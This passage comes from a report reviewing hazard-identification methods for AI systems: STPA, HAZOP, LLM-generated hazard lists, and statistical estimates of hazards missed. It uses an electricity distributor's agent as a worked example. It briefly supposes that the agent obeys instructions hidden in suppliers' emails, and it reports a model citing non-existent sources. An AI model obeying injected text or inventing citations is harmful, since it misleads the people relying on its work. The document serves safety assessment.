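The lead author did the analyses, drawing nine control diagrams, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The unsafe control actions were mostly of three kinds: malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin; bad design decisions or misuse, such as a safety filter with the wrong threshold; and poor coordination, such as developers who receive incomplete safety requirements.

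Some of the most useful findings concern the people around the model. A doctor who trusts an imperfect sepsis alert too much could misdiagnose a baby, even if an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong with the model. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the software effectively controls the doctor, and the control diagram has to change to show this. In the storyboard case, the people who built the image model often used data that another group had collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups.

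Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of scenario that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. The distributor would face this if its supplier replaced the underlying language model overnight, because the new model might write more persuasive orders while the control diagram stayed the same.

These studies show that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, although none of the three systems was an agent. No second team searched the same systems without STPA, so the studies don't show that it finds more hazards than people would in a good meeting. An experienced paediatrician could well have thought of the risk of overtrusting the alert within five minutes.

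*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The software's controllers include the model, a layer that validates its output, a gate for exporting reports and an on-call engineer. The hazards identified include an unlogged model call, a report exported with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The paper presents these as hazards that classical STPA never raises, but the difference comes mainly from the choice of system, since analysts normally study an aircraft or a medical pump rather than the software they are using.

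A much smaller exercise gives some idea of the minimum time needed. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner analysed a staff training programme on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months and spent around 50 hours in total. They judged the result accurate but "not exhaustive". They analysed a curriculum rather than an AI model, so an analysis of the distributor's agent would probably take longer.

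*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that teams building products with machine learning rarely adopt FMEA or STPA.

### Google's pilot

The best-known result from a technology company comes from an STPA pilot on the reliability of Google's services, which two engineers worked on part-time for five months. According to Mylius, citing a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas, the engineers identified defects and claimed that an analysis done in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

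That would be an excellent result for less than one engineer-year of work, but it is a claim about what would have happened. The company would have had to pick out the right findings from all the others and act on them, and a defect looks more important once it has caused an outage. No one compared the results with those of two equally good engineers reviewing the same service in their usual way. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so he has a stake in the method.

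Google's later account, published by USENIX in December 2024, is more informative about how STPA helps. It describes a tool that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. Engineers had worked hard on how the tool calculated new quotas but understood the usage data less well. In 2021 the tool received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service and scheduled a cut to its quota. A safety delay postponed the cut for several weeks, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage.

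The tool had responded correctly to wrong information, as the distributor's agent does when it reads an old line status. An FMEA team that examined only the quota calculation would have found nothing wrong with it. An STPA team also has to trace the feedback, and might have noticed the unreliable figures and the missing warning.

Google has since found hundreds of scenarios this way, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. The article describes their impacts only as wide-ranging, so a reader can't tell how many would have caused a serious outage or how many the engineers already suspected. The method also takes practice. Google's trainers found it very difficult to teach staff to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop.

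### When the uses are open-ended

All four methods work best when someone can describe the deployment. The distributor can list its agent's functions and draw its chain of command. The company that trained the underlying model cannot do this for every customer, since the same model might schedule repairs, write poetry and advise somebody with chest pains. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk standards were mostly written for narrow systems, and that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software.

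Rismani and colleagues met this problem with their image generator. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they analysed how one output, such as a storyboard, is made and shared. The points of control in that process include the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The narrower boundary made the analysis workable, but it covered only one of the system's many uses.

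A model developer can still apply the methods to the parts of its work it does control, such as internal agents, monitoring and the procedure for withdrawing a model. These systems are well defined and have named people in charge, so the developer has no good reason not to draw control diagrams for them. Mylius concludes from one such analysis that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

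Misuse by the public is harder to analyse with STPA. A developer could draw a diagram of a user, a model and a filter, and would soon arrive at "the filter does not block a dangerous request". But the diagram would not show which requests are dangerous. To identify those, the developer needs a taxonomy of harms or people who know about pathogens, fraud and cyberattacks. It can then use STPA to work out how a particular request might get past the filter and who would notice if it did.

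## Using language models to propose hazards

People tire of working through long sets of headings, but a language model can write something under every heading quickly and cheaply, within minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest model tested cost about one cent per HAZOP worksheet. People then have to work out which proposals are true of the system, which repeat each other and which matter, and this takes most of the effort.

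### Four ways to put a model to work

The simplest way to use a language model to propose hazards is to describe the system and ask for its hazards. For the electricity distributor's agent, a model would probably list leaked customer data, wrong work orders and fraudulent emails, much as the three colleagues did in their meeting. This list is still ad hoc. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, considers such one-shot prompts unsuitable for safety engineering because the answers vary in structure and are hard to trace back to the inputs or review systematically.

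An assessor can instead prompt category by category. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) does this with a grid whose rows are the people the system affects and whose columns are ways it could go wrong, such as raising a false alarm or repeating an error. For each cell, the tool writes an unfinished story ("you may be harmed because...") and a model or a person completes it. In the distributor's grid, the cell for "line worker" and "lists a live line as dead" would point directly to the accident, but only if somebody had thought to include that column.

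Retrieval gives the model documents about similar systems to work from. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that searches 649 recorded AI incidents and 2,672 model cards (descriptions that developers publish with their models), then uses GPT-4o to rewrite the results as risks. Model cards can offer little specific information. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 96% had a risk section identical to another card's. Incident reports also have gaps. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses voluntary aviation reports, which under-represent catastrophes because they mostly describe events that people noticed and survived.

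Finally, a model can fill in the steps of an established method. In an early trial on a water heater, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) turned STPA's guide phrases, such as "stopped too soon", into queries, and two analysts judged the answers. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. However, the model also drafts the losses and the control diagram, and nothing ensures that they are complete. If the model left the dispatcher out of the diagram, the tool would create no slots for approving an order, and the finished analysis would still look complete.

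Whichever way the distributor chooses, it has to supply the facts about its own network. A model can't use the fact that line status reaches the database forty minutes late, or that crews work sixteen-hour shifts, unless someone includes it in the prompt.

### Trials with assessors

Buçinca's group gave the same unfinished stories to 98 crowd workers and to GPT-3, for five uses of AI such as hiring and disease diagnosis, and counted the kinds of harm found for each affected group. For software that screens employees' emails for toxic language, the crowd averaged 13.7 kinds, GPT-3 averaged 14.1, and the two together reached 19.2. The combined list contained more kinds of harm than either source's list in all five cases. It was also twice as long, so asking either source for more would have produced some of the gain. But the crowd and GPT-3 produced clearly different mixes of harm in four of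 the five cases, which suggests that each contributed something the other tended to leave out.

*Farsight* (2024) compares a model-based tool with a taxonomy that people read for themselves. The tool, also called Farsight, shows a tree of possible uses, affected people and harms, which a model drafts and the user edits. The taxonomy was a list of 20 harm categories, in a document that also contained Microsoft's questions for modelling harm. Of the 42 participants, 28 used both the document and a version of the tool, on different AI features. They listed about four more harms with the tool than with the document.

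The ratings showed no significant difference in how likely or severe these harms were. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement scores were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the number of harms also favours the tool somewhat, because its users could keep harms the model wrote, while the others had to write every harm themselves.

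A later task, which participants did without help, is more informative. People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and users of a lighter version listed 3.0 more. Those who had read the document listed slightly fewer than before, perhaps because it had tired them. Like Farsight, the document asked about uses and affected people, so the worked examples may have taught participants more than the headings did.

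*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports the most recent trial, in which 54 people worked in teams across ten workshops. Half of the workshops had a GPT-4.1 assistant. The teams assessed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks listed | 96 | 80 |
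| Chatbot: mean severity (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 |
| Chatbot: how specific to this use (1 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Kidneys: risks listed | 46 | 42 |
| Kidneys: mean severity (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Kidneys: how specific to this use (1 to 3) | 1.96 | 1.75 |

Among these ratings, only the difference in severity for the chatbot and the difference in specificity for the kidney system were statistically significant. Even those results are tentative, because the ten workshops covered two uses, several brainstorming methods and two conditions, with only one team for each combination. One unusually talkative team could therefore account for much of a difference.

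The assistant mostly proposed failures of the model's capabilities, while people thought more about systemic and long-term effects. At the distributor, a model might well list many possible errors in work orders before anyone suggested that dispatchers could forget how to plan repairs.

### How many proposals are wrong

Estimates of the error rate vary widely, mainly because researchers judge proposals by different standards. Buçinca and colleagues rejected 7% of their 4,113 examples, and crowd workers had written most of those. To pass, an example only had to make sense, describe a harm and fit the situation.

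In a harder test, Lee and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o, the piping diagram of an industrial process and compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity is a poor measure of validity because a small change in wording can reverse a scenario's meaning. For example, "the control room re-energises the line before the crew leaves" describes a fatal accident, but replacing "before" with "after" removes the hazard.

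Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Results also seem to depend on how much of the analysis the model is given. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone, including STPA, and found that the models failed to build on their own earlier answers. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had models complete individual STPA tasks, compared the results with real analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy.

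Models can also be too ready to agree that a risk applies. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of a risk and an unrelated use, such as unfair discrimination by a system that changes lanes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 32 of the pairs when the prompt stated that the risk applied and 55 when the prompt stated that it did not. The model often cited sources that don't exist. ChatGPT wrote the unrelated pairs, so a few may be more related than intended.

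Tirupathi's group built a system that looks for published evidence for and against each risk. With the first wording, it wrongly accepted 33 pairs, which was no better than the plain model. With the second, it wrongly accepted only 11, but the wording also made it miss 23 of 200 risks taken from real incidents, where the plain model missed none. In one such error, the system was given a tool for forecasting house prices and rejected the risk of poor performance because it found papers on accurate forecasting models. The case came from Zillow, an American property company that had closed its home-buying division over inaccurate price predictions.

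A new hazard may have no literature, so the distributor shouldn't delete an entry just because a search finds nothing to support it. During hazard identification, a false proposal usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed hazard can kill someone, so a high error rate is tolerable if people actually check the proposals. At one minute each, checking all 4,113 examples from *AHA!* would take about 69 hours. Professionals who reviewed that tool warned that it replaced the task of coming up with ideas with the demanding task of reviewing them, and one of Govers' participants admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical" of the model's suggestions.

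### New hazards or new wording

Prompting a model once under each of fifty headings may not produce a wider range of hazards than a single prompt, because the model could reword the same ten hazards under different headings.

The *AHA!* experiment comes close to a direct test, because some of its stories named a type of harm and others did not. Naming one, such as financial strain, changed the mix of answers in all five cases. Separating false alarms from missed detections changed the mix clearly in two cases, more weakly in two others and not detectably for loan applications. Describing an error as single or repeated made no detectable difference in any case, nor did describing it as egregious.

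The grid had 16 columns because it combined four such either-or distinctions. If two of them have no effect, four columns would have produced much the same mix as 16. The wording may partly explain any lack of effect, since a repeated error differed from a single one only by a plural ("posts" for "a post").

These results show that headings steer a model, which is useful when a team wants more ideas about physical harm, but not that headings make the whole list cover a wider range of hazards. To test that, the distributor could request 100 hazards with one open prompt and another 100 by asking for ten under each of the aspect taxonomy's ten groups. Someone who didn't know which list was which would then merge the duplicates within each list and count the distinct hazards. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study outside risk assessment, gives some reason to doubt that the range would widen. It found that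 more specific briefs and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas as a whole stayed within a range that all the models shared.

Duplicate hazards have to be merged before they are counted, and merging them takes judgement. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, people consolidated 107 labels that a model had generated for company risks into eight themes. Software that compares words is a poor substitute for that judgement. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports that its word-matching method gave a match rate between analyses 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compares meanings. It is therefore hard to tell how many separate dangers the paper's 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system represent. Merging by meaning can also combine hazards that should stay separate. "The order closes too soon" and "the order stays open too long" are close in meaning, but the distributor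 needs a different safeguard for each.

More source material can also bring diminishing returns. When *RiskRAG* drew on 15 similar model cards instead of five, the share of known risks it recovered rose from 71% to 78%, but the share of its proposals that matched a known risk fell from 32% to 15%. Many of the unmatched proposals were relevant risks that the original cards had omitted, but others were near-duplicates or belonged to a different model.

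### Why people should judge severity

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. All the cases involved one malfunction, a car that drives forward or applies torque when it shouldn't, in different traffic and weather. The models were usually almost perfect at naming who was in danger, but much worse at explaining how the danger arose. The best score for reproducing the experts' chain of events was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

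The models also had to rate severity, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could regain control, which together determine the required level of safety. The best score for predicting that level was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the most dangerous kind of error, rating a hazardous case as needing only ordinary quality control, from 15% to 41% of hazardous cases.

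Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to rating them unsupervised. That seems right, although the evidence comes from one malfunction and one industry's rating scheme. This is also a reason not to let a model shorten its own list. A team that asked for only the ten most serious hazards would be relying on the model's weakest skill, rating, to decide which hazards to leave out.

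### When everyone asks the same model

If ten distributors ask the same model for hazards, their lists may all have the same gaps. Most of the evidence for this comes from work on creative ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes requests for new fitness products in a hundred fresh sessions. Any one list looks inventive, but the same needs and product types recur across lists, and ideas from separate sessions tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people.

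Switching to another company's model may not make the proposed hazards much more varied. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), ideas from all three model families were less diverse than those from every group of people in the study. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similarity between models to be even more pronounced than repetition within a single model, and suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods contribute. The similarity between models isn't settled, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-evaluates the evidence for it.

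People who work with a language model can take on its narrow range of ideas. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites findings that ChatGPT users produce more ideas but less varied ones, and that people tend to choose among a model's suggestions instead of directing it.

Hazards might behave differently from product ideas, especially if each company supplies detailed facts about its own system. But shared omissions would matter more for hazards. If all ten distributors' lists omit the household generator that feeds power back into a dead line, a regulator who compared the lists could take their agreement as a sign that nothing was missing. Statistical estimates of missed hazards have the same weakness when the searches are not independent.

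As a simple precaution, each team member can write a list of hazards before anyone uses the model. Some of Govers' participants preferred to work this way, and it preserves the ideas the line worker and the dispatcher would have had unaided. The team should also mark which entries came from the model and which version produced them. The team can then see what the model added, and a regulator can tell whether matching lists from different teams were produced independently or came from the same model.

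## Common errors and how to estimate what was missed

A finished table of hazards looks much the same whether the people or language model that produced it searched well or badly. A manager at the electricity distributor who receives ten headings with three hazards under each can't tell from the table alone whether the team missed two hazards or twenty. Some errors do leave signs that a reviewer can look for. Ecologists and software testers have also developed ways to estimate how many items a search missed, and a team can use these for hazards if it keeps the right records.

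### Mistaking a full table for a complete search

People who have filled in every heading tend to feel finished, even if the headings leave out half the subject. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012), which reports an experiment that showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the instructions and main figures.

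The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers warned participants that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. A group of 93 students saw the full tree, while groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three branches removed.

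Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems", but most of it went to the remaining branches. For example, without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", if people had noticed | "All other", actual | Part of the missing share that moved there |
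|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gap as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students moved 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

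In a follow-up study, people who saw an incomplete fault tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A gap in a table of hazards could similarly make the whole system look safer.

These experiments measured how people divided up probability, and the participants might have found the missing branches if asked. But they made too little allowance for a missing battery branch, even though a flat battery is one of the best-known reasons for a car not starting. A missing heading in a taxonomy of AI hazards would be much harder to notice.

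A reviewer should be suspicious if a report gives "we covered every heading" as its reason for calling the search complete, or if the row for other hazards is empty. One remedy is to have somebody who hasn't seen the table list hazards independently. Another is to set aside time for the "other" row and give the team new prompts for it. Slovic and colleagues list six things that experts tend to overlook:

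- human error
- the limits of current scientific knowledge
- how a system works as a whole
- slow, cumulative effects
- people's reactions to safety measures
- single causes that disable several safeguards at once

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. The distributor's team might likewise ask what would happen if a storm cut off both the agent and the radio that crews use to check its orders. When the team considers reactions to safety measures, it might realise that crews could skip the voltage test more often once every order shows the age of its data.

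### Why people overlook a missing branch

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. A printed branch brings to mind examples that a missing one does not. The second was ambiguity, since people might file a cause from a missing branch under one they can see, such as a faulty starter under "battery". The third was that people might trust the tree's designers to have included everything important.

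To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, asked people to generate causes, and examined how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of the effect. Warning a team that the taxonomy's designers are fallible is therefore unlikely to help much. Having people list causes before they see the headings addresses availability more directly, and clearer boundaries between headings should reduce ambiguity.

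Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, challenge this account. They think people start by giving every listed branch an equal probability and then adjust too little. The starting point is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so when three branches are removed, the probability given to "all other problems" rises, but by much less than it should. In their five studies, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

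Equal starting shares would also explain why Fischhoff and colleagues found in 1978 that people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to a branch had only small effects. Splitting can mislead anyone who sets priorities by counting rows. A distributor that used all 72 of AIR 2024's privacy pairings could easily conclude that privacy was its main problem and that electric shocks were a minor one. The team should merge headings until they are similar in breadth before comparing topics, and set priorities by severity and likelihood.

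If Fox and Clemen are right, a team should also divide the same subject in a different way and see whether its judgements change. This takes an hour or two, so there is little need to establish first whether they are right.

### Examples, forms, tired teams and old headings

People who are shown examples tend to list hazards of the same kind, which psychologists call anchoring. A team that began with the scam example in the PRA for AI workbook could well list three kinds of fraud but no injuries to workers. The usual sign is that the listed hazards have the same victim, mechanism or scale as the examples. Team members should each write their own list of hazards before they see anyone else's.

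Taking examples from the news has a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues describe research that compared people's estimates of how many Americans die from each of 41 causes with two newspapers' coverage of those causes. The estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. People thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. The newspapers had printed over three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The coverage may have shaped people's estimates, or the newspapers may have written about what already worried their readers. Either way, the distributor would do better to take some examples from its own repair logs and complaints.

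If the team must name a hazard under all 61 aspects, some entries will be padding, such as "the agent may produce inaccurate output, causing harm". A reviewer can test such an entry by imagining that it refers to a film recommendation service. If it fits just as well, it isn't a useful description of a hazard at the distributor. The same hazard may also appear in different words under several headings, and often no cell records that the team found nothing. Padding is worse than an empty cell because nobody goes back to check it, so the form should accept "none found" with a reason. Each hazard entry should name the part of the system involved and who could get hurt.

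Teams usually start at the top of a taxonomy, so they have the least energy for the bottom headings. If a team finds seven hazards under a heading it reaches at 9 a.m. and one under a heading it reaches at 4:30 p.m., the second topic may be safer or the team may be tired. To find out, half the team can work from the bottom up. If that half finds more hazards under the bottom headings than the other half does, fatigue is the likely explanation. The hardest headings, such as pairs of aspects and the slow loss of dispatchers' skills, should come first in a session.

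Giving the last headings to a language model doesn't entirely solve this, because models can stop early too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code files that each contained a known number of vulnerabilities. When a file had nine, the models typically found three or four. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each but only 46% in files with nine. Newer models probably do better, but asking about one heading at a time is still sensible.

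Headings also go out of date, as the MIT repository's did before its team added multi-agent risks. People then force new hazards under headings that don't fit, or the "other" row grows faster than the rest. Somebody should try to classify each new incident and red-teaming result, and revise the taxonomy when one doesn't fit. Stelling and colleagues criticise Nvidia because its process for adding red-teaming results covers only risks the company specified in advance. They recommend open-ended red-teaming, followed by new risk modelling in every affected area when something novel turns up. If the distributor learned that its agent obeys instructions hidden in suppliers' emails, the team should re-examine work orders and customer records as well as purchasing.

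### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose the distributor asks two teams to search separately. Team A finds 24 hazards and Team B finds 18, with 12 on both lists, so together they have 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 distinct hazards. Team B found 12 of Team A's 24, or half. If Team B also found half of all the hazards there are, then its 18 are half of the total, which must be 36. About six hazards would be on neither list. As a formula:

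estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) / hazards on both = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Biologists count animals with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later check how many deer in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch probably included most of the herd. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) explains how software engineers adapted the method by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

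The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. A common variant by Chapman adds one to each number before dividing and subtracts one at the end, which gives 35.5 for the distributor. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this variant to count links between mathematical results. The standard formula for the variant's margin of error gives a range of about 28 to 43, but the teams have already found 30, so the lower end is impossible. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* notes that such margins often perform poorly in small samples.

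The estimate also depends on correctly matching entries that describe the same hazard. If the teams word three shared hazards so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls from 12 to nine and the estimate rises from 36 to 48. Invalid entries also raise the estimate. If three of the hazards that only Team B listed are impossible, removing them shortens its list to 15 and lowers the estimate from 36 to 30. The team should therefore check and match the entries before calculating the estimate, especially if a language model wrote some of them.

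### Why shared blind spots make a search look complete

Suppose that both teams use the same taxonomy. They again find 24 and 18 hazards, but this time 16 are on both lists. Together they have 26 distinct hazards, four fewer than before, yet the estimated total falls to 24 × 18 / 16 = 27, which makes it look as if they have missed only one.

The formula uses the share of Team A's hazards that Team B also found to estimate the share of all hazards that Team B found. This is reasonable if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. But a shared taxonomy makes both teams look in the same places, so Team B can find most of Team A's hazards even when both teams miss many that don't fit under any of the taxonomy's headings.

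Suppose the agent has 40 hazards, of which 27 fall under the taxonomy's headings and 13 do not. Team A finds 24 of the 27, and Team B finds 18, or two-thirds. If they search independently within the headings, Team B should find two-thirds of Team A's 24 hazards, so the two lists should have 16 in common. The formula then gives 27, which is correct for the hazards under the headings, but neither list contains any information about the other 13.

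Shared training, a shared language model or a few very obvious hazards can have the same effect. Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If Team A concentrates on the software and Team B on the crews, they might find only six of the same hazards, and the estimate would rise to 72.

The best precaution is to make the searches as different as possible. Two separate teams could do them, one using the aspect taxonomy and the other drawing an STPA control diagram. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells a code scanner, shows how much methods can differ. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the scanner's reported flaws in several classes, including SQL injection, and none in four others, including insecure transport. Because the study used the scanner's own findings as the reference, it can't show which method is better overall. But repeated runs of the agent all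 missed those four classes, so comparing the runs would not have revealed the gap.

Comparing the lists one heading at a time also helps. Two teams could agree closely about customer data and hardly at all about line work, and an overall figure would not show this.

### Hazards that only one person found

When more than two people search for hazards, the number that only one of them found helps estimate what was missed. Another searcher would probably add more hazards if many were found by only one person, and few if nearly everyone found nearly everything.

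Suppose four people at the distributor work alone and find 30 distinct hazards. Only one person found each of ten hazards, exactly two people found each of eight, and three or four people found each of the remaining 12. The simplest version of the jackknife, a standard statistical method, looks at how many hazards the list would lose if one person had stayed at home, and uses that to project how many are still missing:

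estimated total = distinct hazards + hazards found once × (people − 1) / people = 30 + 10 × 3/4 = 37.5

Another estimate, by the statistician Anne Chao, also uses the hazards that exactly two people found:

estimated total = distinct hazards + (hazards found once)² / (2 × hazards found twice) = 30 + 100/16 = 36.25

The two methods suggest that about six to eight hazards are missing. Chao's formula can't give an estimate if no hazard has exactly two finders.

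A discovery curve estimates how many hazards were missed from the number of new ones each successive person adds. If the first person finds 14 hazards and the others add 8, 5 and 3 new ones, each contribution is roughly 60% of the one before. If that pattern continued, more people would add about four or five hazards between them, for a total of about 35. The curve depends on who goes first, so the team should average it over different orders. It also flattens when people get tired or run out of prompts, which may happen while many hazards remain to be found.

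### How accurate the estimates are

In an early application of these methods to software inspection, the researchers didn't know the total number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using eight versions of software requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. Each version contained 15 to 29 known defects and had been read by six to eight people. The researchers calculated estimates for every combination of inspectors and compared them with the known totals.

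With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough. The jackknife's median error with three was more than 27%. With four or more, the methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. The estimates were usually too low, which is more dangerous than too high because it encourages people to stop looking. Chao's estimators were close on average but occasionally far too high.

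Other studies broadly agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found that the method underestimates, and that a correction based on experience improved the results. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand and colleagues, 2000) reports less success in correcting estimates using the errors from other inspections. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that experience of its practical use was lacking.

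The distributor should therefore have at least four people search alone before they meet, and treat any estimate from two lists as a rough minimum. Even this may be optimistic for AI hazards. The NASA inspectors read documents of only 16 to 27 pages, yet one defect could appear in several places and inspectors could describe it differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* reports that two people had to consolidate the lists to avoid counting defects twice. Matching is likely to be harder for an AI agent, because its hazards can involve software, crews and equipment at once, and a model update can change them between searches. The "known" totals also included only defects that somebody had eventually found.

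### Planted hazards and later incidents

A team can also test itself on hazards planted by someone else. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial defects to software before testing it. A colleague at the distributor could hide ten hazards in the system description in the same way, such as an approval diagram in which nobody tells the crew about a cancelled order. If the team finds eight of the ten, along with 24 real hazards, its success rate is 80% and the estimated total of real hazards is 24 / 0.8 = 30. The colleague must remove the false details before anyone relies on the description.

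This method can underestimate the total because planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones, as Briand and colleagues report from earlier work. If the team finds only 60% of real hazards, the total is 40. The defects in the NASA experiments were more realistic because they were mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or that developers had discovered later. The distributor can similarly hold back ten hazards from crews' near-miss reports and check how many the team finds unaided.

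Later incidents can be used to test the list. If the distributor records 20 incidents and near misses in the year after its search, and 15 involve hazards on the list, the list covered 75% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The reviewer should use the original dated list and reject matches to vague entries such as "The agent makes a mistake", which would fit almost any incident but wouldn't have led anyone to prevent one.

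This test is biased in two ways. Common hazards account for most of a single year's incidents, so a list can do well while omitting a hazard that causes an accident once in fifty years. And if the distributor uses its list to prevent accidents, listed hazards will cause fewer incidents than unlisted ones, which makes a useful list look worse.

### Records a reviewer should ask for

An empty result means little unless the reviewer knows how the team searched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the range of risks a red team covers can depend heavily on who takes part, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. The following records let a reviewer check for the errors above and recalculate any estimate.

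| Record | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Each person's list from before the first meeting | How far the lists overlap, and how many hazards have a single finder |
| Who took part and what work they do | Whether anyone knew about sixteen-hour shifts or late line updates |
| The instructions, examples and documents they received | Whether the hazards closely follow the examples |
| The version of the taxonomy and any changes to it | Whether its headings are older than the agent's current abilities |
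| The order of the headings and the time spent on each | Whether the number of hazards falls as the day goes on |
| Headings with no hazards, and the reasons | Whether the team considered a topic or skipped it |
| Entries the team merged or deleted, and the reasons | Whether it combined different hazards or dropped an unlikely one too early |
| Entries from a language model, with the prompt and version | Whether two lists that agree came from the same source |
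| The estimate of missed hazards, with the counts behind it | Whether the searches were independent enough to support it |
| Later incidents, compared with the dated list | What the search missed in practice |

The individual lists are the most urgent record to save, because once people have discussed their hazards and merged them into one table, nobody can reliably reconstruct who found what. A team can wait a week to write down why it deleted a hazard.

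## Experiments in other fields comparing structured and unaided search

A team that estimates how many hazards it has missed still doesn't know whether a different method would have found them. To learn that, researchers have to give similar groups different methods for the same task and compare what they find. They have done this with software documents, building sites, an airport control tower and a London clinic service. Most of these experiments are small, and several compare two structured methods without including an unaided group.

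### Software reviewers with questions or instructions

The most informative experiment concerns software requirements, the documents that set out what a program must do before anyone writes it. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) put 48 computer science graduate students into teams of three. Each team reviewed two documents, one for a steam plant's water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The members looked for faults alone for up to two hours, then met to agree on a team list. The researchers could score each list against the faults they knew of, 42 in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control document, none of which they had planted.

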